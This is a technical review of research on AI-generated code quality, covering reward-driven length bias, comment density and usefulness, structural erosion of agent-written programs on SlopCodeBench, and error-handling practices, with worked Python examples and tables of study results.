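Many models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores long answers higher, the language model learns to write them. Kadam cites Singhal and others, who found that improvements in reward came largely from longer responses.

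A different bias can arise when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, originally averaged the adjustment for each response over its tokens. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens received half as much correction per token as an equally wrong one of 1,000, so training penalised long wrong answers too weakly. Kadam cites work that found this bias lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.

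Researchers showed both effects for text responses, not for code. A response can grow because the model explains or reasons more, while the program stays the same length. *RefineRL* (2026), for example, reports that responses grew during training on contest problems and attributes the growth to more analysis and self-checking. Kadam knew of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code. Zhu and colleagues partly tested this for edits. When they asked only for a bug fix, turning reasoning on slightly reduced the excess for most of the models they compared.

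A few studies from 2026 come closer to testing the link between rewards and code length. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) separated the code from the rest of each response and found broadly similar code lengths under several reinforcement learning methods. But comparing the methods doesn't show whether training as a whole made the code longer.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to repair bugs. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, its repairs had an average excess of 0.189 after training. They then used a reward of 0.1 minus the excess for a passing repair and −0.2 for a failing one, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. This reduced the average excess to 0.050, and 78.2% of repairs passed, compared with 73.5% under the tests-only reward. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore leave large edits in place, and a different reward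 can shrink them, but the experiment doesn't show that rewarding correctness causes them.

Reward design also affected program length in *IR4RL* (2026), where models write programs that draw a target image. A reward that favoured early visual progress led to shorter programs than one based only on the finished image.

Judges' preferences could instead make code longer. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude compared pairs of solutions by two other models. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose that solution 76% of the time. If judgements like these were used as the training reward, a model might learn to write more documentation, but the experiment tested only the judges' choices.

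Not all rewards favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise verbose answers to mathematics problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models rewarded for being certain of their answers produced shorter and shorter outputs until they lost the ability to reason. The older findings on text therefore give reason to suspect that training lengthens code, but they can't establish that this happens in a current model.

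### Whether shorter code is better

The main argument for short code is that someone has to read it. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs. In 94.8% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. Extra code also creates more places for faults. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review and the size of a change predicted defects. Most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found affects behaviour, so a reviewer can't safely skip it.

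But code can be short because it is dense. The compact `mean_in_range` function can lose another line:

```python
def mean_in_range(values, top):
    return (lambda k: sum(k) / len(k))([v for v in values if 0 <= v <= top])
```

This gives the same results in two lines instead of three, but most readers would need longer to understand it. Code can also be short because it leaves out checks. For example, version A of the mean-of-a-file program doesn't test for an empty file.

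Goel and colleagues found that automatically trimming patches can easily remove useful code. One method removed every code block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 10.9% of the trimmed patches no longer passed the task's tests. In another method, the models were asked to justify each part of their own patches and remove whatever they couldn't justify. This broke only 1.8% of the patches but removed just 35.5% of the unneeded blocks.

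The added tests, the largest source of extra lines, can be worth keeping. When Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. A team might reasonably accept a patch twice as long to catch more bugs, although someone still has to review the tests.

Removing a line like `kept = []` has no such drawback, because the program behaves the same and is easier to read. With excess scope, someone who knows the program's purpose has to decide whether the extra behaviour is wanted, because that can't be determined from a line count or a passing test.

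## Comments and documentation

A comment's usefulness depends on what a reader learns from it. The test for redundant code would count almost every comment as redundant, because deleting a comment almost never changes what a program does. Judging comments is much harder than counting them, and a high count is poor evidence of good documentation.

### How the counting rule changes comment density

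Comment density, the share of lines that are comments, can vary widely with the counting rule, as this ten-line file shows:

```python
# Copyright 2026 Example Ltd
# SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT

def mean_of_file(path):
    """Return the mean of the numbers in a file.
    The file must contain at least one number."""
    # numbers = [int(line) for line in open(path)]
    numbers = [float(line) for line in open(path)]
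    # statistics.mean is too slow for our largest files
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The first two lines are a licence header, a legal notice that many projects repeat in every file. The text in triple quotes is the function's docstring. Below it is a line of disabled code, an old statement with `#` put in front of it. Only the line about `statistics.mean`, a function in Python's standard library, is an ordinary explanatory comment.

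| What the tool counts | Comment lines | Comment density |
|---|---|---|
| The explanatory comment | 1 | 10% |
| The explanatory comment and the docstring | 3 | 30% |
| Every line that starts with `#` | 4 | 40% |
| Every line that starts with `#`, and the docstring | 6 | 60% |

Leaving the blank line out of the total would raise the last figure to 67%. A simple counter also misses Python docstrings, because Python treats them as strings, but it counts Javadoc comments, the Java equivalent. It can therefore give Java code a higher comment density than equally well-documented Python.

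### Four comments at the same density

Without the header, the docstring and the disabled line, the function has four lines. One is a comment, so the density is 25%. It stays at 25% with any of these comments in that place:

| Kind | Comment | What a maintainer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | `# Add up the numbers and divide by the count` | nothing, if they can read Python |
| Contract | `# The file must contain at least one number` | an empty file is the caller's mistake |
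| Reason | `# statistics.mean is too slow for our largest files` | switching to the standard function would cause a problem |
| Warning | `# This holds every number in memory at once` | a very large file could crash the program |

A contract sets out what callers must provide and what they get in return. An experienced programmer could work out the memory problem from the code, but might not think of it in time. Nobody could work out the reason from the code alone, because it depends on the size of the files and on an alternative that isn't there.

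*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy with five main kinds of comment, which explain what a method does, how it does it, why it exists, how to use it, and what properties it has, such as conditions that must hold before it runs. The paper cites work showing that over 66% of comments in popular Java projects combine several kinds.

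A plain description of a function can also specify what the function is supposed to do. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, a function consists of the single line `return sorted(list)`. This is correct only if capital letters should affect the order, and a reader needs a comment or some other specification to know whether they should.

### How much models comment

In Sonar's comparison of models on Java assignments, comment density was 16.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.4% for GPT-4o. The tasks and analyser were the same, so this nearly fourfold range is good evidence that models differ in how much they comment. Sonar also describes Claude's code as "exceptionally well-documented" and easier to understand, but comment density can't show that. Both models are old, and the figures have no human baseline.

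In real projects, the difference in comment density between AI-generated and human code seems to be small. Mao and colleagues describe AI-attributed code as more comment-heavy than its human controls, but they give the size of the difference only in a chart. In an earlier version of their study, comments made up 18.01% of the lines in AI-attributed files and 17.96% in human ones. The AI-attributed files had more blank lines, and excluding blank lines, the densities are about 21.2% and 20.8%.

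A gap this small could come from how Mao and colleagues found the AI files. They looked for comments crediting an AI tool, so every file in that group has at least one comment. AI-attributed files in the earlier version averaged 257 lines. If the credit takes up one line per file, removing it lowers the comment density from 18.0% to 17.7%, just below the human figure. Developers who credit their tools may also comment more in general.

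Some datasets can't show how much models comment by default. For *MultiAIGCD*, Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025) collected 121,271 generated solutions to programming puzzles, mainly to test software that detects AI-written code. The prompts told the models to leave out comments, so most of the solutions they examined have none, although some models added them anyway. The median human solution has one comment line, but comparing it with the generated solutions mostly measures the effect of the instruction.

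### The quality of generated comments

*On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (Guelman, Leal et al., 2026) compared 415 Javadocs generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo with the originals. The comments covered 142 classes and 273 methods from three large Java projects, all in files newer than the model's training data. The model received the code of one class or method at a time, with one worked example. Two of the researchers scored how well each generated comment could replace the original.

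| Score | Classes | Methods | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: equivalent or better | 71.8% | 52.0% | 58.8% |
| 3: needs minor changes | 14.1% | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| 2: needs major changes | 9.9% | 20.9% | 17.1% |
| 1: entirely incorrect | 4.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

About 31% of the comments were equivalent to the originals, 28% were better and 41% were worse. The abstract gives 58.8% as equivalent and 27.7% as superior, but the 58.8% includes the superior comments.

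The raters' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, and they settled their differences by discussion. They had also replaced original comments that either of them found inaccurate, about 6% of the sample, with newly drawn ones, so the generated comments were compared with a human baseline that lacked its worst examples.

Many of the weak comments lacked information that wasn't in the code the model saw. One method, `setFixedInput`, only stores a true or false value. According to the original comment, false means that an unknown key gives −1, while true makes the code faster but leaves the result for an unknown key undefined. GPT-3.5 wrote that the method sets whether the input is fixed, which adds little to the method's name. Longer code tended to get slightly better comments (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because it gave the model more information. A coding agent can look up how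 the rest of the project uses a method, so these results probably understate what current systems can do.

Guelman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but scored their comments only by similarity to the originals, which is a poor substitute for human judgement. For GPT-3.5's comments, BLEU, a measure of similarity, had a correlation of −0.28 with the human scores. Comments that the raters preferred to the originals scored lower on BLEU (18.9) than entirely incorrect ones (25.9). A better comment often contains something that the original lacks, which lowers its BLEU score.

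*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* has evidence on newer models. The researchers gave 2,735 Python tasks to GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, and kept the answer to each task that a readability formula scored highest. They paired these answers with human solutions and sampled 1,000 pairs. Two of the researchers then looked for problems in the lower-scoring program in each pair. They labelled comments "deficient" if complex code lacked a needed explanation, and "redundant" if the comments only repeated what was clear from the code. Their agreement was good, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the problem.

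| | Human code | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Less readable program in the pair | 733 | 267 |
| Deficient comments | 60 | 10 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The raw counts are hard to compare because the groups differ in size. If the researchers labelled every program, deficient comments affected 8.2% of the human programs and 3.7% of the generated ones, a roughly twofold gap compared with a sixfold gap in the raw counts. Redundant comments affected 0.4% of the human programs and 9.0% of the generated ones, a wider gap than in the raw counts, although the human figure is based on only three cases.

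The human code was also at a disadvantage on missing explanations. For the 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the researchers had removed each function's docstring and turned it into the prompt, so a function that was well explained in its docstring could look poorly documented. The finding about redundant comments is more convincing, because removing docstrings wouldn't reduce how many comments inside the function repeat the code.

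The same researchers found that adding a description of the desired style to a bare request raised Claude 4.6's readability scores. The description covered formatting and naming as well as comments, so the effect of the comments alone is unknown.

### Whether more comments make code easier to maintain

People often treat a high comment density as a sign of maintainable code. That inference depends on four premises:

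1. The additional comments contain something that a maintainer can't easily get from the code.
2. They are correct when someone writes them.
3. They remain correct as the code changes.
4. Maintainers, whether people or coding agents, benefit from them by more than the cost of reading and updating them.

Generated comments are often uninformative. A model that documents finished code can describe what the code does but has to guess why its author chose that approach. An agent that comments on its own code can better explain its choices, because it has the user's request and may have tried alternatives that failed. Comment density doesn't measure whether the comments include those reasons.

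Outright errors are less common, though they can be serious. One Java method in Guelman and colleagues' sample always throws an exception and leaves a collection of values unchanged, but GPT-3.5's comment began by describing how the method replaces those values. Such a comment can mislead a model as well as a person. In one case from *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o correctly traced a short function step by step, but then gave a wrong answer that matched a false comment that the function always returns an empty dictionary. This is only one case, from an old model, but it fits the evidence that comments can sway LLM judges.

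Even a correct comment can go out of date, and tests won't catch it because comments don't run. *LLMCup* (2025) describes a method that developers changed to return true or false. Two automatic tools for updating its comment kept the old description, in which the method returns a list of names. A programmer who trusted that comment would write code for the wrong kind of result.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), the clearest experiment on outdated documentation, tested how Claude Code responds to one outdated line in an instruction file. These files give coding agents standing advice about a project, and Claude Code loads one into each session.

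| Outdated line | Runs that followed it | Runs that took the same path after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | not applicable |

Correcting the outdated line in the instruction file prevented the problem in every run. Removing it prevented most of the problem, so deleting an outdated explanation may be the next best choice when nobody has time to update it. In only 2 of the 133 affected runs did the agents mention the instruction file before they first followed the outdated line, so a reviewer would have trouble finding the cause. Comments in code may have less influence, because an agent sees them only when it opens the relevant file.

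### Effects on readers and coding agents

Experiments with people partly support the premise that comments help maintainers. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) summarises three of them. Takang and others found that comments helped programmers understand code, whatever its naming style. Nurvitadhi and others found a clear benefit from comments on methods but no significant benefit from comments on classes. Börstler and Paech's results suggest that comments make code seem more readable whether or not the comments are good. A reviewer may therefore find heavily commented generated code clear without understanding it better.

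For language models, the largest reported benefit of comments is in repairing bugs. In one example from Vitale and colleagues, according to its comment, a method should empty a queue and notify nearby devices, but the code never sends the notification. Neither a person nor a model could be expected to find that bug from the code alone. To test the effect more widely, Vitale and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five comments for each Java method in a collection of bugs and fixes. They trained two other models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, to repair the bugs. Accuracy was up to three times as high when the models had comments both in training and in use.

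However, GPT-3.5 wrote those comments from the fixed code. This was meant to represent careful documentation, but the comments could also reveal the answer. Comments that described how a method works influenced the repairs most. Such comments would usually just restate the code, but a description of the fixed code gives new information to a model that sees only the buggy version. A model that documents unchecked code may have only the buggy version to work from, so its comments may not help as much.

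Comments also add to the tokens a coding agent has to read, and a comment that only restates the code gives the agent no new information. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) found that Claude Code used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on cleaner versions of projects than on messier versions of the same projects. The cleaning included deleting disabled code in some projects, but it also changed working code, so the result doesn't show how many tokens comments add. Both researchers work for SonarSource.

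Comments that give reasons may be most useful when someone has to decide what to delete. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) tested this on instruction files, which tend to get longer because nobody knows which lines are still needed. The researchers added comments with a likely reason for each instruction and asked an agent to shorten the files. The resulting files were about 12% smaller than those from an agent without the comments, and in later work, 44.2% of the relevant instructions were followed, compared with 37.6%. A maintainer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to delete an odd-looking check in code, but the experiment didn't cover code, and language models judged the results.

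## Structure and its decay under repeated change

Good structure lets a programmer make a change by editing only a few places. If a shop's discount rule is in one function, raising its threshold takes one edit. If the rule is copied across nine files, the programmer has to find and edit every copy, and the existing tests may not catch a missed one.

How far a change spreads depends on the complexity within functions, the division of the program into functions, and the duplication across files. Improving one of these can make another worse. The two files below calculate totals for orders and invoices, both with a 10% discount above 100:

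```python
# orders.py
def order_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total *= 0.9
    return total

# invoices.py
def invoice_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total *= 0.9
    return total * 1.2
```

A new threshold takes two edits here, and a programmer who forgets one will give orders and invoices different discounts. One remedy is to merge the functions:

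```python
def total_price(prices, add_tax):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total *= 0.9
    if add_tax:
        total *= 1.2
    return total
```

This removes the duplication but raises the cyclomatic complexity (CC) from 2 to 3, and every new kind of document could add another parameter and another branch. Changing the tax on invoices now means editing a function that orders depend on. Alternatively, both original functions could call a small helper that sums the prices and applies the discount. That also removes the duplication, without adding a branch, but readers have to look up a second function. This is little trouble with one well-named helper, but hundreds of tiny ones can make a program hard to follow.

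### Duplication in real projects

Mao and colleagues measured duplication in AI-attributed and human-written files from the same projects, counting a block of code as a clone if it also appeared somewhere else.

| | Human files | AI-attributed files |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 27.57% | 14.29% |
| Duplication across files | 26.62% | 13.22% |
| Clones per file | 0.448 | 0.504 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from blocks that recur in different files. The human sample had up to two files for each AI-attributed one, which gave it more chances of a match. But the extra files don't fully explain the difference, because human code still had more duplication across files when Mao and colleagues kept only one human file per AI-attributed file. AI-attributed files can have slightly more clones and still have fewer duplicated lines if their clones are shorter.

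Less duplication doesn't necessarily mean more reuse. The tool behind these figures, jscpd, detects repeated text. It counts a block copied from a neighbouring file but misses a new function that does the same job as an existing one with different code, as with the display component that ChatGPT rewrote in one of Tufano's conversations. Such a function can be harder to maintain than a plain copy, because searching for the original text won't find it. Kadam cites research in which agents missed opportunities for reuse and their pull requests were more redundant than people's, as well as a report by the analytics firm GitClear that the share of copied code is rising.

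### Extending the same program

Mao's duplication figures describe code at one moment, but structure matters most when code changes. Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to follow an agent through a series of changes to its own program. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints.

At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it has to extend that program to meet new requirements. It keeps the working folder but not the conversation, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code, much as a new developer would.

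One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. The tool finds exact text and regular expressions in Python files.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++.
3. It matches patterns in the structure of the code, not just in its text.
4. It can select matches by further rules and fix them automatically.
5. It also supports Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code throughout the program at the first checkpoint will have to rewrite much of it at the second and again at the fifth. Putting all language-specific code behind one interface avoids this, because the agent can then add a language in one place.

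The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, such as its commands and the format of its output. They don't name internal functions or files, and the agent never sees the tests, because either could reveal part of a good design. Many other benchmarks start from a project that people have already organised, so the agent never has to build on its own early design choices.

Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write Python, with a prompt that asked only for a program that meets the specification. A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and earlier ones. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of all checkpoints. Many of the failures were partial. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, passed all the tests of explicitly specified behaviour at 67.3% of checkpoints. Most of the structural results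 therefore describe programs that only partly work.

### Measuring structural erosion

An agent can add a feature by writing a new function or by adding branches to an existing one. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

where SLOC is its number of source lines. The square root limits the effect of length, so quadrupling a function's lines without adding branches only doubles its mass. Erosion is then a share:

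erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, and three functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √16 = 16 each, or 48 together. Only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 72 / (72 + 48) = 0.60.

Suppose a new feature needs four more decision points. If the agent adds them to the large function in 13 new lines, that function has a CC of 16, 49 lines and a mass of 112, and erosion rises to 112/160 = 0.70. If the agent instead puts them in a separate 16-line function with a CC of 5, that function adds a mass of 20 and erosion falls to 72/140 = 0.51.

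### How agents' code changed

Erosion rose from start to end in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem. The redundancy ratio, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a rule for wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. In the first version of the study, which had 20 problems and 11 models, Orlanski and colleagues reported 80% for erosion and 89.8% for redundancy, so the erosion result changed less between versions.

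The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. Some of that growth came from the programs getting longer, but the CC of the most complex function in each program also rose, from an average of 27.5 to 69.0.

The clearest example is a resource manager that Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC rose from 13 to 92, which increased its mass about eighteenfold. The function first used `argparse`, Python's standard module for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that had two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The branches were nearly identical, but the agent never moved the shared logic into a helper. Adding another option would take two more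 branches, whereas `argparse` needs one line and accepts both forms.

The table gives averages over all checkpoints for three families of models.

| Model | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
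| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Newer GPT models wrote less eroded code than older ones, while newer Claude Opus and Kimi models wrote slightly more eroded code. The model families ran in different coding tools, but the tool probably explains little of this difference, because Kimi K2.5's erosion was 0.71 or 0.72 in all three tools it ran in.

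### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that mention quality. The anti-slop prompt ("slop" is their informal term for verbose, badly structured code) tells the agent to avoid things such as very large functions, heavy nesting, long `if`/`else` chains, and "a ton of helper methods". The plan-first prompt gives similar advice and asks the agent to plan before coding and refactor afterwards.

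| Model | Measure | Plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Erosion | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| | Checkpoints solved | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Erosion | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| | Checkpoints solved | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| | Checkpoints solved | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The anti-slop prompt reduced average erosion by a third to more than half. With it, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had lower erosion than the average human repository in the study (0.34). The high erosion under the plain prompt is therefore partly due to the lack of instructions about structure, rather than a limit on the models' ability.

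However, the prompts mostly lowered the starting level and rarely stopped the rise. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The agent received the same advice at every checkpoint, so a lack of reminders between checkpoints can't explain the decay.

The prompts may also have made the programs less correct. GPT 5.5 solved 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. But each figure comes from a single run, and one early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint, so a few errors could explain much of the gap. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT 5.5 still did worse with the anti-slop prompt (24.0% compared with 28.1%), but GPT 5.4 did slightly better (25.5% compared with 23.5%).

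### Later models and feedback on complexity

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran four later models on 35 of the 36 problems. It compared agents that got no message about quality with agents that got one of two messages after each turn that changed code. One, a reminder, gave general advice, such as simplifying nested branches and moving separate tasks into named functions. The other, a complexity report, gave the same advice and listed every changed function with a CC above 6.

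| Model | No message | Reminder | Complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

These are erosion scores at the final checkpoint. The first and last columns are approximate because they combine the reminder scores with average differences that sometimes cover slightly different sets of problems.

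With no message, GPT-6 Luna's final code was more eroded than the average for any model in the original study, although erosion tends to be higher at the end than on average across all checkpoints. So a newer model doesn't always write better-structured code. The reminder alone was enough for Haiku 5.5 to remove most of its erosion, while the other three models needed a message identifying the functions that were too complex.

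Unlike the anti-slop prompt, the complexity report almost entirely prevented the rise, with average erosion no higher than 0.022 at any checkpoint. But an agent can lower erosion just by splitting a large function into smaller ones. To test for this, Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that were called from only one place back into their callers, in both the code written with the complexity report and the code written with the reminder. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion between the two sets of code remained.

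This test is strict, because dividing a long function into well-named parts can help a reader even if each part has only one caller. When Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, they judged that 17 had split the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for the three models, which splitting alone wouldn't achieve. So the agents did simplify their code, but by much less than a fall in erosion to nearly zero suggests.

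Giving agents reports on both complexity and test coverage may slightly reduce correctness, but the effect is uncertain. Agents that got both reports passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than agents with the reminder, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.1. Counting runs with no result as zero increased the loss to 4.0 points and made it statistically significant.

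Kadam ran thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that those with higher pass rates on DeepSWE had less erosion on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. Three were much weaker open models that solved under a fifth of the DeepSWE tasks. A few points so far from the rest can produce a strong correlation, so this one may be weak evidence about differences among the strongest models.

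### How fair the comparison with human code is

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories to see whether agents' code is unusual. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history and took the repository's current scores from the latest one.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average redundancy ratio | 0.44 | 0.19 |
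| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Redundancy ratio rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

Agents' code was about twice as eroded as human code and more than twice as redundant. Erosion rose in only about half of the human repositories, but redundancy rose in them nearly as often as it did in agents' code, so growing redundancy is not specific to AI.

The two groups contain very different software. The agents' programs are new and small, and many are command-line tools, which often put their options and commands in one large function. The human repositories include mature libraries and frameworks with far more functions, so one bad function has less effect on the total. Popularity doesn't explain the gap, because repositories with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 and those with at least 10,000 averaged 0.37. But stars are a poor measure of age or size, and they don't distinguish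 a tool from a library.

Chapados and colleagues' results on other tasks suggest that erosion depends heavily on the type of task. When the same four models rebuilt 25 existing Python libraries from specifications, with no message about quality, their average erosion was about 0.20 to 0.35, which is similar to or below the human average. A library's specification fixes many of the functions that other programs call, so part of the division into functions is already set, whereas SlopCodeBench leaves it to the agent. The models also updated published projects to their next release. Average erosion in those projects started at 0.33, and updates by agents with the reminder changed it by less than 0.001 for every model. Most of the code in the updated projects was still the original, which would hide much of any damage. Even so, the high erosion on SlopCodeBench is best read as a result about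 agents designing whole programs alone, not about all the code they write.

Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code as in people's, by 0.0264 per checkpoint compared with a median of 0.0053 per sampled commit. Checkpoints and sampled commits are not equivalent steps, so the fivefold difference doesn't compare rates per feature or per line changed. At each checkpoint, agents changed lines amounting to 97.4% of the program early in a problem and 29.5% late in it. A commit to a mature project may change only a few lines, and years can separate two sampled commits.

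Because of the cutoff at a CC of 10, a small change to the code can also make erosion change sharply. In the worked example, removing two decision points from the large function lowers its CC from 12 to 10 and the program's erosion from 0.60 to 0. Orlanski and colleagues tested how well erosion predicts later results with cutoffs of 8 and 12, but not whether the gap between agents and people stays the same. However, the gap is unlikely to come only from borderline functions, because the most complex function in each of the agents' final programs had a CC of 69 on average.

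The comparison of redundancy has a more serious weakness. Some of the rules came from complaints about AI-generated code, so they may be better at finding faults typical of models' code than faults typical of people's. The rules also have a large effect on the results. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, they flag 32.7% of the lines in Claude Opus 4.7's code, while only 8.4% are clones. One rule flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`, but the choice is largely a matter of taste. The leaderboard lists 341 patterns and gives Opus 4.7 a redundancy ratio of 0.36, compared with 137 rules and a ratio of 0.48 in the paper, so a score from one version can't safely be compared with a human average from the other.

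Taste affects the level of redundancy more than its rise. As agents extended their programs, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines that the rules flagged grew by only 0.3%. Duplication isn't always bad design. The human repository for the `transformers` library has a redundancy ratio of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. A developer may have to repeat a fix in several files, but can change one family without breaking the others.

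Some of the human repositories probably contain AI-generated code, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. This effect seems minor, because median erosion rose by only 0.014 and the median redundancy ratio by 0.002 in the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024. All of these measurements are for Python, and the results may differ in other languages. In Improta and colleagues' data, human-written C functions were more complex on average than Python ones, so a cutoff of 10 would probably catch more ordinary human functions in C.

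It is hard to tell whether erosion makes the next change more difficult. An early post about the project, *slop code bench*, reported a preliminary finding that accumulating erosion constrains progress. In the later paper, Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and cost at the next, and found little support for the earlier finding.

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
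|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest CC of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent's next extension worked, and line count predicted both outcomes better. Line count may predict them well partly because programs are longest at the later checkpoints, where there are more old features to preserve and the new requirements may be harder. A fairer test would have agents implement the same new requirement in two versions of a program that behave identically but differ in structure.

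## Robustness and error handling

A robust program behaves acceptably when its input is invalid or when something it depends on, such as a file or a network connection, fails. Researchers also use "robustness" for the stability of a model's output when someone rewords the prompt, which is a property of the model and not of the code it writes. A model is robust in this second sense if it writes version A of the mean-of-a-file program however the request is worded, even though that program crashes on an empty file.

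Robustness also differs from reliability over time and from security. Version A could run reliably every night for years on well-formed files without being robust. Security is about deliberate attacks. One missing check can matter for both robustness and security, because an attacker can deliberately send the same bad input that a user might send by accident. But a program that handles bad input well can still be insecure, for example if it rejects every malformed file but leaks passwords.

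### The main practices

Many of the practices below involve exceptions, signals that interrupt a program when something goes wrong. Code can catch an exception with `try` and `except` in Python, or `try` and `catch` in Java. If nothing catches it, the program normally stops.

| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Validate input | reject a word in a file of numbers |
| Check for null (a missing value) | make sure a customer record exists before reading its address |
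| Check return values | in C, test whether a request for memory succeeded |
| Handle specific exceptions | if the settings file is missing, use the default settings |
| Release resources | close a file even if reading it fails |
| Retry | repeat a network request that timed out |
| Fail with a clear message | name the file and line that caused the problem |

A more robust version of the mean-of-a-file program uses several of these:

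```python
def mean_of_file(path):
    numbers = []
    with open(path) as file:
        for n, line in enumerate(file, start=1):
            try:
                numbers.append(float(line))
            except ValueError as error:
                raise ValueError(f"{path}, line {n}: not a number") from error
    if not numbers:
        raise ValueError(f"{path} contains no numbers")
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
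```

The function still stops on bad input, but the error message shows the user what to fix. It has no handler for a missing file, because Python's error message already includes the file's name. It also accepts a line containing `nan`, Python's value for an undefined number, and one such line makes the whole mean `nan`. Whether to reject that line depends on what the files are for.

Retrying is safe only if repeating the action does no harm. Reading a file twice is harmless, but charging a card twice is not, unless the payment service detects the duplicate. Retry code can also cause new failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in the software that runs a language-model agent, describes a retry helper that developers added to fix one silent failure. The helper then silently stopped twenty scripts partway through.

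### Scoring code by its conditions

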